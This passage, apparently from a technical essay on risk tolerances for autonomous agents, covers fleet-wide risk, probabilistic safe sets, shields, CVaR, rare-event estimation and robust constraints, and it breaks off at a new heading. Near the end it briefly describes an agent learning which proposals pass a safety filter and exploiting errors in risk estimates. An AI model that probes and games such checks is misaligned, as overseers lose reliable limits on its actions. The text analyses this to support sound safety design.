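Risk also adds up across copies of an agent. Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a hazard per day. If the hazards are independent, the company has a 1% chance of at least one on any given day and a 97% chance over a year. Identical agents may also share a fault that makes them all fail on the same day. In the extreme case, hazards occur on only one day in a million, but all 10,000 agents have one that day. The expected number of hazards per day is 0.01 in both cases.

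A daily limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of any hazard in the fleet would reject the independent agents and accept the ones that fail together. That is reasonable if a single failure is a catastrophe. If the harm grows with the number of failures, the company also needs a limit on how many agents may fail at once, or a CVaR limit.

Dividing the total allowed risk equally among the agents in a fleet can be as wasteful as dividing it equally over time. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, propose a market in which agents in effect buy risk. The price rises or falls until their combined demand matches the total. Agents with more to gain from a risk therefore receive more of it, and each can still plan separately.

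### Which unit to choose

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, each of whom gives an agent ten tasks a day, with 25 actions per task. By the union bound, a tolerance of 1% per year for the whole service then implies these equal shares:

| Unit | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| The whole service, per year | 1% |
| One user, per year | one in 100,000 |
| One task | one in 365 million |
| One action | one in 9 billion |

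The agent can check risk against a limit only when it is about to act, so it needs either a limit for each action or a running total of risk for the task. But a limit per user or per year is a better starting point, because designers can redefine an action or a task more easily than a user or a year.

As with the depots and the aircraft, who bears the harm should determine the scope of the limit. If an error harms only the user who gave the task, a yearly limit per user fits, since a user's own risk doesn't rise when other people join. The number of accidents then grows with the number of users, just as it grows with traffic under aviation's limits per flight-hour. If one error could harm the public, people outside the service bear the combined risk from all its users, so the limit should cover the whole service. When the number of users doubles, the company must then halve the tolerance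 per action.

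## From which states can an agent stay within its tolerance?

An agent can divide its tolerance among future actions only if it knows how risky they will be, and their risk depends on where its earlier actions have taken it. Suppose a warehouse robot must take ten steps inside a marked region. In the main corridor, a slow step takes it out of the region with probability 0.001 and a fast step with probability 0.02. The robot can also turn onto a loading ledge. The turn is as risky as a slow step, but the ledge is too narrow to turn back on, and each further step has a 0.005 probability of a fall.

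A controller that checks only the next step can't distinguish the turn from a slow step. But over all ten steps, the robot has a 1.0% chance of leaving the region if it moves slowly along the corridor and a 4.5% chance if it starts by turning.

### The probabilistic safe set

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, define the probabilistic safe set as the states from which some policy keeps the system inside the permitted region over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. A state inside the permitted region, such as the ledge, may still be outside this set.

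Abate, Amin and colleagues (2007), in *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, write out the calculation, which runs backwards from the last step N. For a state s inside the permitted region,

V_N(s) = 1

V_k(s) = max over actions of E[ V_{k+1}(next state) ]

and the value of any state outside the region is 0 at every step. V_k(s) is then the highest achievable probability of staying inside from step k to the end, and the safe set contains every s with V_0(s) ≥ 1 − ε. The zero outside the region means that coming back in later doesn't undo a violation. The best policy needs to know only the current state and the time. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that remembering the past or choosing at random can't improve on it.

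For the robot, the corridor and the ledge both have a value of 1 at the end. With one step left, the corridor's value is 0.999 and the ledge's is 0.995. With two steps left in the corridor, a slow step gives 0.999 × 0.999, the turn gives 0.999 × 0.995, and a fast step gives 0.98 × 0.999. The slow step gives the highest result, which becomes the corridor's value, and the calculation moves back another step. The table shows the total risk of each action if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

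| Steps left | Slow step | Fast step | Turn onto the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 2.00% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 2.10% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 2.39% | 2.08% |
| 10 | 0.996% | 2.88% | 4.51% |

With ten steps to go and a tolerance of 1%, the corridor is in the safe set and slow is the only allowed action. A robot that starts on the ledge needs a tolerance of at least 4.9%. If the job takes eleven steps, even the corridor is outside the safe set at a 1% tolerance, because eleven slow steps have a total risk of 1.09%.

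### From safe states to allowed actions

If the tolerance is 3%, the robot may begin with a fast step, since the total risk is 2.88%. After a step of risk r without a violation, the tolerance that remains is

1 − (1 − ε) / (1 − r)

which is 1.02% after the fast step. A second fast step would have a total risk of 2.78%, so the robot must go slowly from then on. The allowed actions therefore depend on the state, the steps left and the tolerance left.

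A shield is an external filter that enforces this rule on an agent. It checks each proposed action, allows it if the agent can still stay within the tolerance afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. The shield needs only the proposed action and the table of values, so the agent can be a learned policy that nobody fully understands. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Samuelson and Yang, 2018) describes a looser version from earlier work, in which the controller pursues its usual objective and switches to a safe action near the boundary of the probabilistic safe set.

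A shield must also keep track of the remaining tolerance. If it compared every proposal with the original 3%, a fast step would always pass, and ten fast steps have a total risk of 18.3%.

Bad luck can also take an agent out of the safe set before any harm occurs. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of being pushed onto a ledge where its risk is 5%, and faces no other danger. Its total risk is 0.5%, which is within a 1% tolerance. If it is pushed, its risk rises to 5%, and a shield that enforces the 1% limit in every state will block every action. The designer then has to choose a fallback.

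### Counting the size of the violation

A probabilistic safe set treats all violations alike. For a pond that has to hold stormwater, an overflow of an inch counts the same as one of three feet. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, replace the probability with CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes. Let g(x) be the distance by which state x exceeds its limit, negative if it is below the limit. The risk-sensitive safe set is

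{ x : min over policies of CVaR( max over time of g ) ≤ r }

with a tail share α. If r is half a foot and α is 1%, a starting water level belongs to the set when some way of working the valve keeps the peak overflow in the worst 1% of cases to half a foot on average.

The set shrinks as either r or α falls. A lower r allows less overflow. A lower α limits the average to more extreme cases, which can only raise that average, so fewer starting levels pass.

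The probabilistic safe set is a special case of the risk-sensitive set. If g is 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, and α is 100%, CVaR is the probability of a violation, and r is equivalent to ε. If g is instead measured in feet and r = 0, the risk-sensitive set lies inside the probabilistic safe set with tolerance α, because CVaR can be zero or less only if the pond overflows with probability at most α.

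When r is positive, neither set has to contain the other. Suppose α and the tolerance are both 1%, r is 0.25 feet, and g is 0 whenever the pond doesn't overflow. A pond that overflows by 0.1 feet in half of all storms passes the CVaR test but fails the probability test. A pond that overflows by 3 feet in 0.5% of storms passes the probability test but fails the CVaR test, because its CVaR is 1.5 feet.

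Samuelson and Yang's risk-constrained safe set applies the CVaR limit to each step separately, given what has happened so far. Loss is the distance from the permitted region, so it is 0 inside the region. A loss limit of zero therefore forbids any violation, whatever the tail share, and the resulting set lies inside every probabilistic safe set. With a positive loss limit δ, they prove that the system stays within δ of the region for T steps with probability at least (1 − α)^T, where α is the tail share. For a tail share of 1% and ten steps, this lower bound is only 90.4%. Raising it to 99% requires cutting the tail share to about 0.1%. (Samuelson and Yang write α for one minus the tail share, so their set shrinks as their α rises.)

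The method was tested on a simulated shop that should keep its stock between 0 and 100 units. Demand averages 20 units a day but can exceed 32, the most the shop can order. The lowest stock level in the safe set rose with the number of days remaining, because several days of peak demand in a row would drain the shop faster than it could restock. The shop can therefore be nearly empty on the last day, but not at the start of the week.

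### A pond that is too small

Chapman and colleagues (2019) examined whether a stormwater pond is large enough. The pond overflows at five feet and drains through a valve one foot above the bottom. Their simulation covers four hours in 48 steps, with the runoff at each step drawn at random from ten values. They computed the safe sets for 66 water levels and nine tail shares, 594 combinations in all, which took about three hours and six minutes on a laptop. To check the result, they simulated 100,000 runs for each combination. They could do this because the best policy for a single pond is obviously to keep the valve open.

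The pond is probably undersized. For most of the tail shares, its CVaR is at least a quarter of a foot of overflow even if it starts empty, so the safe set is empty for any loss limit below that. This fits the average runoff, which would raise the water by 6.2 feet in four hours if none drained away. No valve setting can solve this, so the remedy has to be a different pond or outlet.

The calculation was least accurate for small tail shares, which matter most for rare harm. At worst, the computed score was about 20 times the simulated one. Because the score grows exponentially with the overflow, a factor of 20 corresponds to only 0.3 feet of water, and the error is on the cautious side. A more serious weakness is that the simulation draws a new runoff value every five minutes, although the researchers derived the spread of values from differences between whole storms. High and low values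 largely cancel out within each run, so the simulation probably understates the worst storms.

### Plans that stop looking best

CVaR is also time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a reservoir operator wants to minimise the average damage in the worst 10% of cases. Heavy rain has a probability of 5% and causes damage of 200 whatever the operator does. After light rain, the operator can release water, which always causes damage of 60, or hold it, which causes damage of 100 with probability 5%.

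| CVaR for the worst 10% | Release after light rain | Hold after light rain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rain | 130 | 147.5 |
| After light rain | 60 | 50 |

Before the rain, the operator plans to release, but once light rain has fallen, holding looks better. This is because heavy rain initially takes up half of the worst 10% of cases, leaving room for only the worst 5.3% of light-rain cases. An operator who recalculates after light rain averages over the worst 10% of light-rain cases, which includes more of the harmless ones. Always switching in this way raises the CVaR at the start from 130 to 147.5.

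One remedy is to stick to the original plan, which is called pre-commitment. Another is to update the tail share along with the state. If the operator uses 5.3% after light rain, holding scores 95 and releasing scores 60, so the original plan is still the better choice. Chapman and colleagues' 2019 method works this way, so their grid combined every water level with nine tail shares. They argued that the calculation is exact but left the proof for later.

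Samuelson and Yang avoid the inconsistency by setting a new limit at each step, but their guarantee then weakens with the number of steps.

Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoid the extra variable by using an upper bound:

CVaR( max g ) ≤ ln( E[ Σ exp(c × g) ] / α ) / c

Here the sum runs over the time steps, and the designer picks c, which must be at least 1. The expected sum can be computed by ordinary backward recursion. Since α only divides the result, one calculation works for every tail share. In a simulation of two connected stormwater tanks, this method found 66% to 84% of the starting states that belonged to the safe set under the same policy, and wrongly excluded the rest. The bound is poor for very small tail shares because it keeps rising as α falls, while the true CVaR can never exceed the worst possible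 overflow.

### When there are too many states

The backward recursion must compute a value for every state at every step. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so researchers use grids and other approximations, as *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) explains. The 2007 paper by Abate and colleagues gives the example of one heater serving several rooms. With ten temperature intervals per room, three rooms need 4,000 grid states and six rooms need 7 million.

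Small tolerances make this worse. The paper proves that the error in V is at most proportional to the width of the grid cells, with a factor that grows with the number of steps. The result is useful only if this error is smaller than ε. By this bound, going from a tolerance of 1% to 0.01% requires cells a hundred times narrower, which for three rooms means a million times as many cells. *An approximate dynamic programming approach to probabilistic reachability for stochastic hybrid systems*, by Abate, Prandini and colleagues, proposes an approximate recursion to reduce the burden, but its error would also have to be smaller than ε.

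Control barrier functions avoid the table of values. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge, and the controller accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to an obstacle and η is 0.2, a robot ten metres away may approach to 8 metres, then 6.4, and so on without ever reaching it. The controller looks only one step ahead, so the designer must find a function for which a suitable action always exists. Distance alone is a poor choice for a fast car with weak brakes, because the car may be unable to slow down enough to meet the condition.

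Sharma and Sivaranjani made the risk tolerance ε adjustable by requiring the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε when the obstacle's position is uncertain. For 99% confidence, their scenario approach needs 216 samples of that position at a tolerance of 0.1, 3,045 at 0.01 and 39,618 at 0.001. Their simulated quadcopter took a longer, more roundabout route at 0.001, and they judged 0.05 the best compromise.

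That figure applies to each tenth of a second and isn't the probability of a collision during the flight. A ten-second flight has 100 opportunities to break the condition, but the quadcopter can break it by approaching too quickly and still miss the obstacle.

### The need for a model

Backward recursion also requires the probability of each next state, and any error in these probabilities carries over to the shields and safe sets computed from them. *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty* (Modares, 2022) shows that for linear systems, a designer can sometimes learn a safe controller directly from recorded data, even when the data are insufficient to identify the system's dynamics. The method also estimates from the data the smallest tolerance such a controller can meet. But its guarantee applies to only one step at a time, and Modares warns that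 risk can accumulate to an unacceptable level over a long period.

Near the boundary of a safe set, a tiny error in the estimated risk can change whether a state counts as safe. If the true risk of the warehouse robot's slow step is 0.0011 instead of 0.001, ten slow steps have a total risk of 1.09%. That exceeds a tolerance of 1%, so the robot has no safe action from the start.

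## Can a very small tolerance be checked against data?

The warehouse robot lost its only safe action when the risk of a slow step was 0.0011 instead of 0.001. An engineer would have to record about a million steps, including roughly a thousand failures, to tell those two values apart reliably. Nobody can collect a thousand severe failures, and the engineer's record often contains none.

### What a clean record shows

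Suppose that N independent trials produce no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, so at 95% confidence

p ≤ 3 / N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to apply this "rule of three", which the statistician Hanley published in 1983, before concluding that an operation is safe because no patient has been harmed. A thousand trials without harm support a bound of 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality gave 3.9% for the same record because it also covers harms of intermediate size and records that contain some harm.

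Checking a tolerance of one in a million therefore requires three million trials without harm. Checking aviation's tolerance of one in a billion per flight-hour requires three billion hours without harm, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

Even a good system would probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the one-in-a-million tolerance, it has a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the tolerance. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to 4.7 million.

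In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the testing. They use a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts this to 114 years, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Testing faster than real time helps when software receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, a program that gets one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years, but flight-control software gets ten or more inputs a second, so testing it would be no faster than running it in real time.

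They also tried extrapolating from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

### Choosing an action from sampled cases

The rule of three applies only to an action chosen before the trials. Suppose a planner instead tests 1,000 actions, all slightly riskier than the tolerance, with 3/ε trials each. About 50 will have clean records by luck, and the planner will choose one of those.

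The scenario approach, in which the planner takes the cheapest action that is safe in all of N sampled cases, allows for this selection. If the problem is convex, a standard bound guarantees that the action meets the tolerance when

N ≥ (2/ε) × ( ln(1/β) + n )

Here n is the number of decision variables, and β is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails because the sampled cases were unusually mild. Choi and colleagues give a requirement of 7,992 cases for a tolerance of 0.1%, a β of 5% and one decision variable.

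The fuel merchant needs fewer than half as many winters as the general formula requires. The cheapest stock that is safe in every sampled winter equals the highest demand in the sample. It breaks the tolerance only if every sampled demand was below the level that demand exceeds with probability ε, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^N. So 2,995 winters are enough, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Extra decision variables give an optimiser more ways to fit its plan to the sample, so with 50 depots to stock, the general formula requires 105,992 cases.

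The bound holds for any distribution, so the planner doesn't need to know which one applies. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, every case adds a constraint to the optimisation problem, and the cases must come from the real distribution. A tolerance of one in a million requires eight million winters. A computer can simulate that many, but the guarantee then applies to simulated winters rather than real ones.

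### Tolerances below one in N

A planner with too few cases might count the failures in the sample and require their share to be at most ε. This check stops working when ε is below 1/N, where N is the number of cases. One failure in 1,000 cases is a share of 0.1%, so any smaller tolerance, whether one in 2,000 or one in a billion, requires zero failures. An action with a true risk of one in 2,000 has a 61% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 cases, and its estimated risk is then zero.

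Deo and Murthy ran this check on a simulated network with 30 distribution centres and 1,000 samples of demand. The light-tailed version had one joint constraint for all the centres, and the heavy-tailed version had a separate constraint for each.

| Target risk | True risk, light tails | True risk, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
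| 0.001% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

At the strictest target, the light-tailed plan was 3,000 times as risky as intended. A rough calculation gives the same floor of 3%. If each of the 30 centres stocks enough for the highest demand in its 1,000 samples, each has about a one-in-1,000 chance that the next demand will be higher, so the chance that at least one centre runs short is about 3%.

### Sampling where the failures are

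Plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on cases without a failure. By a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million samples. Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change by giving each failure the weight

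(probability under the true distribution) / (probability under the sampling distribution)

The cable with a load of 5.25 breaks when the normally distributed wind reaches 4.75, which has a probability of one in a million. If an engineer samples winds with a mean of 4.75 instead of 0, half of them break the cable, and about 540 samples give the same accuracy as 100 million from the original distribution. Engineers use this method, called importance sampling, for autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee for a finite number of samples.

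The estimate can be badly wrong if the sampling distribution neglects one of the ways to fail. Suppose the cable's anchor also slips whenever wind from the opposite direction exceeds 3 units, which has a probability of 0.135%. The shifted samples practically never include such a wind, so the estimate stays at one in a million and its apparent error stays small, while the true risk is over 1,300 times higher. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with rare failures of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". If a few samples do land in the neglected region, their very large weights make the estimate unstable.

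The weights also require the true probabilities. A language model computes the probability of each of its outputs, but probabilities for wind or demand come from a fitted distribution. Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020) add in *Optimization under rare chance constraints* that most sampling distributions suit one particular action. When an optimiser moves to another action, different outcomes cause failure, so it may need a new sampling distribution.

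Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more common ones. For an event with a probability of one in 100,000, it might estimate the chance that the wind passes a low threshold, then the chance that such a wind also passes a higher one, and so on through five steps of about 10% each. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. The method needs a measure of how close each case came to failure. Language models have no natural measure of closeness to a safety violation, so *SCARCE* learns one from data.

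### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory depends on such a measure too. A statistician can extrapolate from 1,000 measurements of wind force but not from a list of 1,000 passes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three standard shapes. The statistician can fit the right shape to the largest measurements and extend it to levels nobody has measured.

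In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of requests to a language model to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. For each request, they computed the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it gave one. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests above it, then extended the line. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of tests, some with only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. Such forecasts can help a developer decide which problems to fix before release, but a possible error of a factor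 of ten is large when certifying that a model meets a tolerance.

They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 requests (25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals), randomly divided into a test set and a set that stood for later use. This probably put paraphrases of the same original into both sets. If so, the experiment tested the forecast on more requests but on few new kinds of request.

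Deo and Murthy extrapolate whole plans by finding the best plan for a loose tolerance of 20%, which 1,000 samples can support, and scaling it up. With light tails, a plan 2.9 times as large had a true risk of one in 100,000. With heavy tails, a plan 34 times as large had a risk of about nine in 100,000. Both plans cost close to the minimum for their level of risk.

However, Deo and Murthy knew the risk of each multiple only because they knew the distribution. They acknowledge that nobody could verify such a small risk from the 1,000 samples. Their limiting formula can't verify it either, because it is exact only as the starting tolerance approaches zero. Starting from 20%, it assigns the 2.9-fold plan a risk of about 0.9%, nearly a thousand times the true figure. Because the formula overstates the risk here, a planner who relied on it would buy far more capacity than necessary.

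### Finding the most probable failure

Tong and colleagues do without sampling. Large deviation theory implies that when a very rare event happens, it usually happens in nearly the most probable way. For a given action, their method searches for the most probable case in which the hazard occurs. If the uncertain quantities are normally distributed, this is the failing case nearest to the average, measured in standard deviations. If its distance is d and the boundary of the failure region is roughly flat there, then

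P(hazard) ≈ Φ(−d)

where Φ(−d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −d. A second version corrects for the curvature of the boundary. The size of the calculation doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

They fitted three different distributions to 1,000 days of prices, then estimated the probability that a portfolio of 50 stocks would lose at least a fifth of its value in ten days. The figures are chances in a million.

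| Fitted distribution | 10 million samples | 100,000 samples | Flat boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Mixture of two normals | 66 | 60 | 220 | 75 |
| Mixture of three normals | 57 | 40 | 250 | 58 |

The curved version comes close to the result from 10 million samples in every row. For the normal distribution, that result rests on only five failures, so the agreement to within 4% is partly luck. The choice of distribution matters far more than the choice between the flat and curved versions. With the same price records, the estimated risk is over a hundred times higher under either mixture than under a single normal distribution. At a tolerance of one in 100,000, a planner would accept this portfolio under the normal distribution but reject it under either mixture.

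Tong and colleagues then chose the best portfolio at a tolerance of one in 10,000. Their method met the tolerance in all four runs and took at most 197 seconds. Two sampling methods with 100,000 samples took between 7 and 19 minutes and exceeded the tolerance in three of four runs.

### Scaling the decision

Choi and colleagues keep the scenario approach but cut the number of cases by adding a safety margin. Each sampled case must be safe for a scaled version of the decision:

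g( s^(−r) × x, ξ ) ≤ 0

The designer chooses s, which is at least 1. As in Deo and Murthy's cost formula, r is 1 for capacity that has to cover demand and can be −1 for an investor. The merchant's stock must therefore cover every sampled winter even after division by s. The investor's portfolio must stay within its loss limit even if every holding were s times as large. The number of cases needed becomes

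N ≥ ( 2 / ε^(1/s^k) ) × ( ln(1/β) + n )

where k is the tail index, which is higher when extremes become unlikely faster. It is 1 for an exponential distribution and 2 for a normal one.

For a tolerance of 0.1%, 99% confidence and one variable, the ordinary approach needs 11,211 cases. With normal uncertainty and an s of 1.2, the scaled approach needs 1,359. The planner collects enough cases for a tolerance of about 0.8% and relies on the shape of the tail to get from there to 0.1%.

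The margin can be expensive. For the merchant's normally distributed demand, a stock of 131 units would meet the 0.1% tolerance exactly. The merchant would typically buy about 138 under the ordinary approach and 159 under the scaled one. The scaled figure is higher because the factor of 1.2 also multiplies the 100 units for an average winter.

Choi and colleagues found a smaller loss in experiments on a portfolio of 20 assets, the dimensions of a column and an abstract problem with three quadratic constraints. They used milder scaling and tolerances down to one in 100,000. Both approaches generally stayed within the tolerance, and the scaled solutions were slightly worse on cost or return. In the abstract problem, at the strictest tolerance, the ordinary approach found no solution in 100 attempts, while the scaled approach succeeded every time. By the formulas, the ordinary approach needed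 1.9 million cases with three constraints each, compared with about 280,000 for the strongest scaling.

This guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only in the limit. For any exponent below 1, such as 0.9, the true risk is at most ε raised to that exponent once the tolerance ε is small enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for "small enough". Choi and colleagues consider the difference negligible in practice. But at a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, ε^0.9 is 3.2 in 100,000, more than three times the tolerance.

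### If the tail does not continue the pattern

Choi and colleagues knew the tail index in each experiment because they had chosen the distributions. Their condition covers normal, exponential and Weibull tails but excludes power laws. Suppose the merchant assumes a normal tail and sets s to 1.2, but demand exceeds z with probability 1/z². For a tolerance of one in a million at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 165,000 winters of data. Under the power law, making the stock 1.2 times as large divides the risk by only 1.44, so the merchant's plan has a 79% chance of breaking the tolerance, although the guarantee allows at most 1%.

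The merchant could have noticed this mistake, since 165,000 draws from that power law would include values that a normal distribution practically never produces. But a separate cause of failure may not appear in the data. Suppose a crane hits the cable in one use out of 10,000. A record of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of containing no crane strike. An engineer could model the wind perfectly, calculate a risk of one in a million and be wrong by a factor of 100. More wind data or a better method of extrapolation wouldn't help, because the engineer's model would still leave out crane strikes.

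The rule of three also applies to unfamiliar causes of failure. A thousand uses without an unfamiliar kind of failure show only that such failures have a probability of at most 0.3% per use. After N uses, any claim that the probability is below 3/N depends on some other reason to believe that the list of causes is complete. Such a reason is especially hard to find when people are looking for weaknesses. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt, since an attacker who does can invent requests unlike any in the sample.

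### Evidence other than trials

Engineers often calculate a small probability from larger ones that they can measure. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could cause an accident, then estimate the probability of each from its parts. If three backup pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. But if a flood disables all three once in 100,000 attempts, the true risk is about 10,000 times higher than that estimate.

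*Science and Its Limits*, an essay from 1986, compares such an assessment with experience. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study put the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The melt at Three Mile Island came after about 700 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt by then was 3.4%. The plant differed from the reactors in the study, which in hindsight explained most of the discrepancy, but the essay warns that analysts can never be certain they have found every relevant sequence. The next 1,500 reactor-years passed without a melt, which supported only 78% confidence that the probability was below one in 1,000 per reactor-year.

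Independence is even harder to establish for software, because every copy of a program has the same bugs. Designers can have separate teams write several versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't show that the versions fail independently at the required level. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs, checking that they fail together only once in 10 billion takes as many trials as testing the pair directly. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

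A mathematical proof can rule out some failures without any trials. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler call for such proofs in life-critical computer systems and argue that they are practical only if engineers design the system for them from the start. Reliability analysis also requires a design with few interacting parts. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't protect against hazards the specification leaves out.

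Analysts can include knowledge from before the trials as a prior probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends this when there are no observed failures, and warns that using the upper 95% bound as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a new valve with no failures in 300 trials has an upper bound of 1%. A planner who treats 1% as its failure probability will prefer an old valve known to fail 0.5% of the time, although the new one is probably safer.

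The prior has to be based on real experience, because at very small tolerances it largely determines the answer. If an engineer's earlier knowledge is equivalent to a million failure-free trials, another 1,000 lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only from 3 in a million to 2.997 in a million.

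## How can a tolerance hold when the risk estimates may be wrong?

At very small tolerances, a risk estimate depends heavily on assumptions and may be far from the truth. A controller chooses the most beneficial action that passes the limit, and a dangerous action passes only when its risk is underestimated. Overestimates and underestimates therefore don't cancel as they roughly might if the controller chose its actions at random.

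Suppose a delivery robot has a tolerance of 1%. It can take one safe route, with a risk of 0.5%, or any of several faster shortcuts, each with a true risk of 3%. For each shortcut independently, the estimator gives 0.9% one time in ten and about 3.2% otherwise, so its estimates are correct on average. The robot takes a shortcut whenever at least one has an estimated risk within the tolerance.

| Shortcuts | Chance that at least one passes | Average true risk of the chosen route |
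|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 99% | 3.0% |

The estimated risk of the chosen route is never above 0.9%, but with 50 shortcuts its true risk is three times the tolerance. The effect is strong here because the errors are independent. If a single mistake lowered all the estimates, 50 shortcuts would be no worse than one.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias when a developer estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the most aggressively optimised one that still looks safe. An agent that learns by trial and error which proposals pass a filter is also searching through candidates, and may try millions.

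The estimator could underestimate each shortcut's risk only about 0.2% of the time if the chance that any of the 50 passes is to stay below 10%. A remedy must therefore either cover all the candidates at once or check the action the system chose.

### Allowing for every distribution in a set

A distributionally robust constraint replaces the single estimated distribution with a set of plausible ones. The planner may take an action only if

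Q(hazard) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in the set

If the true distribution is in the set, every action that passes is within the tolerance, no matter how many actions we choose among.

The extra caution required depends on the set of distributions considered. Suppose the fuel merchant estimates that demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One common set contains every distribution within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate, a measure of difference that uses the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. With a radius of 0.1, this set includes a normal distribution with a mean 4.5 units higher. Another set contains every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the estimate. A Wasserstein set contains every distribution reachable by moving the estimate's probability a limited distance, here at most 1 unit on average. The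 table shows the stock the merchant needs for each set.

| Tolerance | Estimate taken as true | KL set | Same mean and standard deviation | Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123 | 151 | 199 | 227 |
| 0.1% | 131 | 244 | 416 | 1,134 |
| 0.01% | 137 | 548 | 1,100 | 10,140 |

At a tolerance of 1%, raising the mean by 4.5 units would by itself require a stock of only 128. The KL set requires 151 because it also contains distributions that look almost normal but put slightly more than 1% of their probability on extreme demand. The Wasserstein set requires even more because moving 1% of the probability by 100 units shifts the distribution by only 1 unit on average. At a tolerance of 0.01%, the same average shift can move 0.01% of the probability by 10,000 units.

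Deo and Murthy prove that this pattern is general. As the tolerance approaches zero, KL sets, Wasserstein sets and sets based on means and variances all make the cost of capacity grow at a fundamentally faster rate than in the original problem. When demand had light tails, a KL set with a radius of 0.1 raised the cost in their simulated distribution network by 33% at a tolerance of 5% and by 120% at a tolerance of 0.8%. When demand had heavy tails and each distribution centre had its own constraint, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

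Other measures of difference have less extreme effects. With the χ² divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, the cost stays within a constant factor of the original for light tails but grows roughly as the square of the original for heavy tails. Only a divergence whose penalty rises exponentially with the ratio roughly preserves the cost's growth rate for both light and heavy tails.

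The set that adds the least cost contains every joint distribution in which each uncertain quantity keeps its own estimated distribution. Planning against this set raises the cost by at most a constant factor, however strict the tolerance. Deo and Murthy recommend it partly because a planner can estimate each depot's demand separately far more easily than all the demands together. But it protects only against mistakes about how the demands are related. The merchant faces a single demand, so the set contains only the original estimate and gives the merchant no protection.

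A robust constraint still holds after conditions change if the new distribution is in the set. Past data can't show how large the set must be, so someone must also choose its radius. Some changes fall outside a set of any radius, as crane strikes did for the engineer who modelled only the wind on the cable. An agent that searches for errors in the risk estimates gains nothing while the true distribution is in the set, but once it is outside, the search will favour actions whose danger the set leaves out.

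### Using the highest risk under any plausible theory

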